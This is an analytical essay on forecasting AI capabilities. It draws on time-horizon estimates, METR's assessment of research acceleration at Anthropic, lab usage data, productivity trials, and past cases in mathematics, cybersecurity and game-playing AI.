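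| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

If the software horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold in the same seven months. On these figures, the gap grew by half at 50% success and tripled at 80%, which supports Naam. The 16-minute estimate is also close to the 12 minutes that his ratio implies.

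But the slow growth at 80% depends on October's flatter slope, which a small error in the measured success rates could have produced. If agents had finished 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the slope would be 0.64 and the 80% horizon 32 minutes. The horizon would then have grown 2.5-fold, about as fast as at 50%. Worse performance on long tasks would have lengthened the 80% horizon because it would have made the curve steeper. METR has warned of the same problem with its own 80% horizons. Success rates for tasks of a few minutes would give a firmer answer, because the calculation wouldn't extend the curve so far beyond the data.

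The 50% horizon is therefore better for estimating the lag. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. OpenAI's agents reached about the same level on delegated research tasks in October 2026, 14 months later. That is within the range of 7 to 18 months estimated from the paired grading of software patches, although both estimates rely on the same formula and its assumptions. The 14-month lag is also only for succeeding unaided at tasks that someone had already defined well enough to delegate, so the lag for choosing the tasks could be much longer.

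### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI agents do a growing share of research, the research should speed up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated whether this was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks at Anthropic and the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

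Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measure of acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

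METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with faster growth. If dprkay is right, some of the acceleration was a one-time gain from a bigger model, and a forecaster who extended the 1.9 rate would predict too much growth.

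METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that share and the 1.9 estimate are both right, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because there was no comparison group of researchers working without AI and METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

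Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them. Even with access to the hidden evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

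This uncertainty means that even people inside Anthropic, with almost all the data, may not be able to tell which side of a threshold they are on. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

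METR's index covers well-specified tasks, so its finding is narrower than AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding doesn't show that models are getting better at choosing research directions, or even that research without a clear target has sped up. But if METR is right about the cause, agents with weak research judgment have already made AI progress considerably faster by doing the well-specified parts of the work. Some of the effects people expect from an AI researcher could then arrive before an AI has a researcher's judgment, and a forecaster who waited for judgment to improve would notice them late.

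### Ability and adoption

Company records reflect both improvements in agents and changes in how much people use them and for what. For example, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, at list prices, and $2,400 in October. Use roughly quadrupled in about two months, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would have grown by about 40%. OpenAI says the increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models or changes in how the agents behave.

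Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied records from Codex and found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as much. The lawyers may have found new uses for much the same ability, so the increase doesn't measure how much better AI became at law. Among individual Codex users, the share who asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. These requests show that users became more ambitious, but they don't show how often the agents succeeded.

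Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an indicator with a similar weakness, the share of AI research that AI itself performs. The Rundown AI reports that, on this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Such a share can jump when an agent becomes just reliable enough for people to hand over a whole class of tasks, even if its ability has risen smoothly. The jump would still matter to the company, but extrapolating from it would be a poor way to forecast ability.

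Estimating research output from the amount of code written requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

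Asking researchers directly has not worked well so far. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months, but the choice was hypothetical. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

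### Trials that assign AI at random

A randomized trial avoids some of these problems by choosing at random which tasks people may do with AI. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and AI slowed them down. Afterwards, they mistakenly believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up substantially, although the follow-up trial is too unreliable to show by how much. In the raw results, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both 95% intervals included zero, so the conclusion that AI now helps rests partly on METR's judgment about the work missing from the trial.

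Some developers refused to take part, and others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on a third of tasks and 10% on the rest, for an average saving of 27%. If developers hold back the entire first group, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

Timing each task also becomes misleading when people run several agents at once. A developer might need an hour to do each of four tasks by hand, but two hours per task when four agents work on them simultaneously. Task times would suggest that AI had doubled the work time, even though the developer finished all four tasks in two hours instead of four. Working this way is now common at OpenAI, where more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents in October.

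Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how much AI helps a person, not what an agent can do alone. A company could separate ability from adoption in its own records by saving the tasks that researchers delegated in March, along with the files and systems the agents used, and giving the same tasks to October's model. It could also send a random share of new requests to an older model without telling the researcher which model did the work. If the company followed each request for several months, it could include tasks whose success wasn't clear at first, which OpenAI's September charts left out.

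## Past cases in mathematics, security and earlier AI

Company records of AI use go back only a year or two, but the outcomes of older cases are known. A forecaster can use these cases to check whether a measured result came before the later ability, whether it predicted that ability better than the date alone, and how often similar results were not followed by such an ability.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

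In 2021, all AI systems struggled with simple word problems for schoolchildren (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer 92% of a standard set of them. Yet no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2023, according to Kontorovich's *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). A specialised system from Google DeepMind reached silver in 2024, one point short of gold, and several systems reached gold in 2025.

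Research results followed within months. In February 2026, AI models solved over half of the first ten problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems they have solved but not published (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the largest possible number to grow barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + δ, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI (2026) gives a later refinement with δ = 0.014.

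In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Claude Fable 5 had found the counterexample. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning in London. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

| Date | Result | Months after Olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|
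| March 2023 | 92% on school word problems | −28 |
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver | −12 |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | 0 |
| February 2026 | Over half of ten unpublished research problems | 7 |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 12 |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 16 |

The contest results came 7 to 16 months before the research results, depending on which research result counts. That was enough time to prepare, but few people used it. In September 2025, Kontorovich correctly guessed that the Olympiad would be too easy for the leading systems by the next summer. Claude Fable 5 completed all six of the 2026 problems, according to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). But Kontorovich's optimistic case for AI producing new theorems and theories was "within a decade", and important new theorems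 came about eight months after he wrote.

Early in 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* still described AI as nowhere near solving major open problems. In October, even after the summer's results, a mathematician in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) wrote that they had thought one of OpenAI's new theorems was "complete science fiction". That theorem ruled out part of the region where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could lie, and the full proof of the hypothesis came six weeks later.

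The mathematician Terence Tao made a better forecast in 2023, when he predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor of research by 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. No AI system had yet scored at the Olympiad, so a good forecast was possible without the contest results.

### Did contest scores predict how much would follow?

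The amount of progress was even harder to foresee than its direction. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025. A forecaster who extended that historical rate of less than one a year would have expected less than half a solution in those six months, which was too low by a factor of more than 60.

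AI accounts for nearly all of the increase. According to the same analysis, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

Olympiad gold was a correct sign of the direction of progress, but extrapolating from it with the time-horizon method would have given a much slower advance than occurred. Contestants have nine hours for six problems, or 1.5 hours each. If an open problem would take a mathematician five years of full-time work, or about 10,000 hours, it takes about 6,700 times as long as an Olympiad problem, a difference of 12.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the predicted date for a 50% success rate on such problems would have been late 2029.

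The forecast is less wrong than it looks, because the first successes came from many attempts. With a horizon of 1.5 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a 10,000-hour problem. A company that tried 4,000 such problems could expect about two successes even if its models had not improved since the Olympiad. The number of famous problems solved depends on how many a company tries as well as on how good its models are.

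AI companies have often reported the problems their models solved without saying how many they tried. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that successes get announced and failures don't. OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many others it had tried. OpenAI's October release was more informative. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. The model had fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems posed.

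*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on a fixed list of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $50 per conjecture.

| System | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, built for proofs | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with a budget of $200 for each. That was only a few percentage points better than the previous generation of models, and Adamczewski saw no qualitative jump. Yet Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Steady improvement on ordinary problems evidently gave little warning of which famous ones AI would resolve. Mathematicians have probably paid little attention to most of these conjectures, so on average they may also be far easier than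 a famous problem.

Success also rose with spending, by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the budget. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect. The researchers first gave the ten problems to several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none. About a month later, the researchers tested four systems that could work for up to 24 hours, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten. Three of the four were academic teams' programs that called public models many times. A forecaster who saw only the 30-minute test would have badly underestimated what was already possible.

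In the third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems by itself and an academic system called ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). These results suggest progress, since the earlier seven was a combined total for four systems, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches because both the problems and the grading changed. With only ten problems, a score of seven is also compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

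### Have theory and choice of problems followed?

AI progress in mathematics has so far gone from contest problems to open problems, and both are measurable because someone can check the proofs. It is harder to tell whether AI has also got better at choosing problems and building theories, because there is no checker for either.

Almost nobody has tested whether AI can find good conjectures and definitions. *First Proof* (2026) describes its problems as covering only "the final and most well-specified stage of math research". In June, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, but that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. Models may therefore be better at it than the record suggests.

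There are some hints that AI can contribute to new ideas. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for certain extreme cases among ways of shuffling cards. According to Quanta Magazine, its program relied on a structure that nobody had asked about and that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. The mathematicians recognised the structure by studying the code, since AlphaEvolve had not identified it as a new idea.

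An AI model also chose the problems in *OEIS Open*. The researchers gave Gemini 2,649 conjectures and asked it to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. Nobody has reported whether mathematicians would have chosen better. For 47% of the problems on the final list, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence cites no literature, which suggests that importance was not the main consideration.

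Models have shown more originality within proofs. One system solved a problem in the second First Proof batch in a new way that impressed the referees. But the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results, and they often explained routine steps in detail while passing quickly over the hardest step. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results, which doesn't fit the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

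Tao gives a reason why theory may not follow automatically. When human mathematicians solved hard problems, they usually also produced new techniques, trained students and developed theories, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for the rest. If companies optimise heavily for solved problems, that number may rise without matching gains in the others. Like Thurston, Collas (2026) puts understanding first in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, and calls theorems and proofs only the "residue" of the work.

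Understanding may still come from these proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could use them to do new things. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, gave "a moderated yes" when asked whether the unit distance result had taught mathematicians something about the problem. But such judgments are slow. Tao describes absorbing a result into textbooks as the slowest stage of all, so if an AI built an important theory in 2026, experts might need years to recognise it. For now, we can't tell from the mathematical record whether theorem-proving gives early warning of these other abilities.

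### From security challenges to real software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models on security challenges since 2023. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed 50%, and one model had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

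Results outside the tests came soon afterwards, and the web page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists several. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which the attackers had used Claude for 80–90% of the operations. In January 2026, the company AISLE used AI to find all 12 flaws fixed in a coordinated release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of the flaws dated from 1998. Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries that other automated tools had already searched extensively. Willison mentions that in late July, Anthropic reported weaknesses in cryptography that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

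The lag depends on which test score counts as the warning. For the OpenSSL flaws, it is about two years from the 10% score in early 2024, but only a month or two from the 50% score. The spying campaign came at about the same time as the 50% score or slightly earlier. Nobody had said in advance what score would mean that models could find flaws in real software, so there is no objective way to choose between these figures.

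The models themselves may not have lagged in real-world ability at all. Lyptus Research estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours on security challenges (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*), and the same model found the 500 flaws. The general-ability explanation predicts that one model would do well at both. But both tasks are fairly measurable, because people can usually confirm a software flaw once they know where to look.

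Test scores were a poor guide to the speed of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

The longest tasks show the size of the miss most clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 45 minutes by April 2026. With β = 0.6, a model with a 45-minute horizon would succeed on an eight-hour task about 34% of the time and would have about a 1 in 650 chance of completing six in a row. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in AISI's set on every attempt, so the set could no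 longer measure how good it was.

In November 2025, the software trend would have predicted progress in security somewhat better than AISI's first estimate, which was based on the security trend alone. AISI calculates from METR's data that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to its revised figure for security. This is one of the few cases where results in one field would have improved a forecast in another, though only briefly, since neither trend predicted the April jump.

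The challenge scores gave defenders good reason to expect AI to find real flaws, but didn't reliably show when it would. The February estimate was internal at the time, so outsiders couldn't use it. AISI cautions that its tests don't show how well models would do against defended systems. Mythos Preview completed one of its two simulated attacks on company networks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, but nobody was defending those networks.

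Security scores may be more useful for predicting how already measured abilities will spread, which is easier than predicting new ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested for security, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. After a closed model shows an ability, defenders therefore have perhaps half a year before that ability becomes much harder to restrict.

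### Chess, a quiz, Go and the bar exam

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. *Newsweek* had advertised the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips made for chess, and scored them by rules its designers had tuned for chess. None of this could help it plan a business or advise a client, and it had no way to take such a task as input.

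IBM's Watson is a clearer false alarm because IBM itself said that medicine should come next. After Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, IBM began to develop it for medical use. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on its Watson project and stopped it in 2016 without putting the system into clinical use. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

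The quiz was a poor test of what a cancer specialist does. Most answers were names or titles that appeared in Watson's stored text, and the host announced at once whether an answer was right. A specialist has to interpret incomplete records and choose among treatments when the evidence conflicts. The result may take years to appear, and doctors may disagree about the best choice.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It had learned partly by playing against itself, in games scored by the rules of Go. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. The same training method worked for all three games, but each game needed a separately trained network, and the one that had learned chess could not play Go.

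AlphaGo showed fairly well how developers would later train AI, but it was a poor guide to what AI would do next. Within five years, it had not led to a system that could do open-ended professional work, so by that deadline it was a false alarm. In 2024, however, AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method to help reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is also based on self-improvement through automatically scored practice.

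King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks science is well suited to AI because, like chess and Go, it is abstract. But King observes that people are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. In chess and Go, the rules already set the player's goal.

Professional exams are a different kind of false alarm, because the systems that passed them were general-purpose. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% on a simulated US bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed once. Compared only with people who had passed, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays, which are the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's writing and the hardest to mark.

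Even a score near the average of qualified lawyers would have been a misleading sign of GPT-4's ability to do legal work. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also keep track of a case for months, ask a client for missing facts and recognise when to seek help. The exam doesn't test these skills because, in people, they tend to come with the knowledge it does test. GPT-4 had much of that knowledge but lacked most of these skills.

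The forecast was too early, but not entirely wrong. In September 2025, 30 months after GPT-4's exam, experts judged the best model's work on GDPval at least as good as a professional's about half the time. By December 2026, 45 months after the exam, the best agent could complete 46% of a set of legal-procedure tasks. Expecting AI to do useful legal work within four years of the exam would have been roughly right, though predicting that it would replace lawyers within two would have been a false alarm.

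### Narrow systems and general models

A narrow system's high score on one task is almost no evidence about other tasks, because nothing connects them. Deep Blue could have become much better at chess without gaining any ability in law. A general model uses the same parameters for every task, so gains in one field can carry over to another, although in the training experiments they often didn't.

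A specialised system won silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The OpenAI model that won gold in 2025 was a general-purpose reasoning model, according to The Decoder, as was the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture. The gold was therefore much better evidence about AI in general, although it was only a small improvement on silver. The results on the 492 conjectures support this, since general models resolved two to three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost per solution.

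The bar exam shows that a reliable warning requires both a general system and a test of the skills that limit performance on the later task. A good Olympiad solution and a proof of an open problem both require a long argument with no fatal errors. The bar exam and legal practice both require knowledge of the law, but much of the difficulty in practice comes from incomplete facts and long tasks. For a forecaster, this overlap in limiting skills may matter more than whether the two tasks belong to the same profession.

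### Abilities that surfaced without a warning

Some abilities appeared before anyone had a score that predicted them. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained only to predict the next piece of text. When a prompt contained a few examples of a task, such as translations or sums, GPT-3 could often do the next one without further training. It got 80% of three-digit additions right this way, while a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% right.

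Before GPT-3, researchers had measured a steady fall in language models' error in predicting text, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before a model could learn from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 was not a complete surprise, because GPT-2, released a year earlier, had shown weak signs of doing tasks it was not trained for. Still, no published score would have let a forecaster predict when learning from examples would become useful.

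A second kind of miss occurs when a test exists but the evaluators use it badly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave school word problems to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. With ordinary examples in the prompt, it solved 18%. When the examples included step-by-step working, it solved 57%. The model was the same in both tests, so a forecaster who saw only the lower score would have thought the ability was still a long way off when the model already had it.

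In the third case, an open-ended ability appeared before the corresponding checkable one, the reverse of the usual order. In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to work on a problem about an optimisation method from 1983. According to Quanta Magazine, the model kept producing incorrect proofs, but the steps before each error were often new and useful. Ryu kept the correct parts, fed them back to the model, and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days. The full proof took a few more days.

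Although a checker would have failed every one of those early attempts, the model was already a valuable research partner about seven months before an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture by itself. Johannes Schmitt, another mathematician, noticed the same change during 2025, when models became good conversation partners despite their many mistakes. Nobody was scoring this ability, so the only evidence of it was mathematicians' reports. In this case, a forecaster would have learned more by asking the people who used the models than by waiting for a model to produce a proof that passed a checker.

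### Hits, false alarms and misses

The table classifies the cases by what a forecaster could reasonably have expected at the time. The deadlines are a matter of judgment.

| Measured result | Later ability | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Solving open problems | Followed in 7–16 months | Hit, but between two checkable tasks |
| Security challenges, 2024–2025 | Finding flaws in real software | Followed in 0–24 months | Hit on direction, poor on pace |
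| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Choosing problems, building theories | No agreed test | Undecided |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Broad reasoning | Nothing followed from it | False alarm |
| Watson, 2011 | Advice on cancer treatment | Main project ended after five years | False alarm |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Open-ended professional work | Method reappeared in 2024 | False alarm at five years |
| Bar exam, 2023 | Legal work | Partial success after 30–45 months | False alarm at two years |
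| None | Learning from examples in a prompt | Surfaced in 2020 | Miss |
| School problems without working, 2022 | Multi-step arithmetic | Already present | Miss |
| None | Useful help with unfinished proofs | Noticed in 2025 | Miss |

This table cannot give a reliable success rate. Two of the six alarms with a verdict were hits (33%), but even if the six were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The sample is also biased, because people remember results that turned out to matter or failed spectacularly.

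Selective memory alone can make past warnings look more or less reliable than they were. Suppose that 20 of 100 striking results were eventually followed by the ability people expected. If a historian remembers all 20 hits but only one in eight of the 80 false alarms, the list will contain 20 hits and 10 false alarms. The success rate will appear to be 67% instead of 20%. If the historian looks mainly for famous failures, the apparent rate will be too low.

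The two hits are not independent either, because they happened within about a year of each other and came from models made by the same few companies. They may count as little more than one observation of a period of fast progress. The three older alarms came from systems that worked quite differently from today's models. The verdicts also depend on the deadlines. The bar exam, for example, would count as a hit if the forecaster allowed four years.

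Misses are the hardest to count, because an ability has to be noticed before it can be listed. If a current model is good at something nobody has thought to test, that ability is missing from the table and would be missing from a forecast for the same reason.

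## Using measured results to forecast unmeasured abilities

We can't tell from past cases how soon open-ended abilities will follow the measured gains of 2026, so forecasters have to make an assumption about how the two are related. Anthropic's writers think skills that are harder to score are improving along with the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that progress in the skills developers train will become a weaker guide to progress in other skills.

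### Do harder-to-score skills keep pace?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an essay about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). They consider whether progress might stall because more data and computing power can't produce research judgment, and they think this is unlikely. Every capability Anthropic can measure, they write, "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. They suggest that AI systems may learn research taste as they learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for a time.

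Their strongest figure comes from coding sessions at Anthropic. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. If Claude's time horizon on these tasks had doubled every four months, as the software horizon does, the time-horizon formula with β = 0.6 would give a success rate of only about 46% in May. Either success on these tasks rises unusually steeply as models improve, or something besides ability changed. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term, and a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. "Open-ended" here means that the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like, but the answer may still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, Claude found the setting that was crashing thousands of training jobs and confirmed the fix.

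A second test is closer to research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's next step. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, the 95% interval for that rise runs from about 1 to 25 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its pace is unclear. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also acknowledges that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

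Ord made the opposing argument eight months earlier, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). It starts from how much a model can learn from each *token*, a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, where models learn to predict the next token of existing text, each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the training. In RLVR, a pass-or-fail checker provides at most one bit per attempt:

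information = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

Here *p* is the model's success rate. The formula gives 1 bit at 50% and 0.29 bits at 5%. An attempt at a long task can take a million tokens, so the model may learn roughly a millionth as much per token as it does in pretraining.

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning gives models less breadth than pretraining does. It produced superhuman players of single games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, so a better score in one subject tended to come with gains in untested ones. Ord expects this link to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and users to discover fewer abilities that developers didn't know about.

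The calculation sets a limit on how much a model can learn from a reward, but not on how widely it can apply what it learns. A single bit that strengthens the habit of checking one's work could help in many fields, whereas much of the information in web text is nearly worthless, as Ord acknowledges. Partial credit would raise the limit. Still, the uneven transfer in the training experiments fits Ord's hypothesis, and Anthropic's example of jokes is only weak evidence against it, because language models could already explain jokes in 2022, when companies improved them mainly by pretraining.

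Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI taste and judgment are quite bad in many fields and are improving substantially more slowly than general skill as an agent (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, April 2026; "SWE" is software engineering). One possible reason is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, which Greenblatt guesses is advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If the measured horizon doubles every four months, a comparable improvement in judgment would take about 8 to 12 months.

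### Three models of the lag

Suppose the best models have a horizon of 32 hours on measurable work, doubling every four months, and a horizon of one hour on open-ended work. The measurable horizon is five doublings ahead. The open-ended horizon could grow in at least three ways.

| Months from now | Measurable work | Open-ended: same rate | Open-ended: half the rate | Open-ended: ceiling of 8 hours |
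|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 128 | 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 | 7.9 |

At the same rate, the lag stays at 20 months whatever the level. This is the simplest reading of Anthropic's "same curve".

If the open-ended horizon grows at half the rate, it doubles every eight months and takes 40 months to reach 32 hours. The lag also grows by four months each time the horizon being forecast doubles. For example, measurable work reaches 512 hours after four doublings, or 16 months, while open-ended work takes nine doublings, or 72 months, which is a lag of 56 months.

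The last column follows an S-shaped curve, h(t) = 8 / (1 + 7 · 2^(−t/4)), with *t* in months. Open-ended ability levels off at 8 hours and never reaches 32. Ord expects models that learn from human text to slow down near the top of the human range, where there is little left to copy, but he doesn't forecast a ceiling. Favaro and Clark allow for a ceiling in the scenario they consider unlikely. A new training method could remove the ceiling, so "never" holds only for methods like today's.

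A single measurement of the lag is not enough to tell these models apart. In all three, measurable work passed the one-hour mark 20 months ago, so the lag today is 20 months. If open-ended work is in fact improving half as fast as measurable work, a forecaster who assumes equal rates will expect 32-hour open-ended work 20 months too early and 512-hour work 36 months too early.

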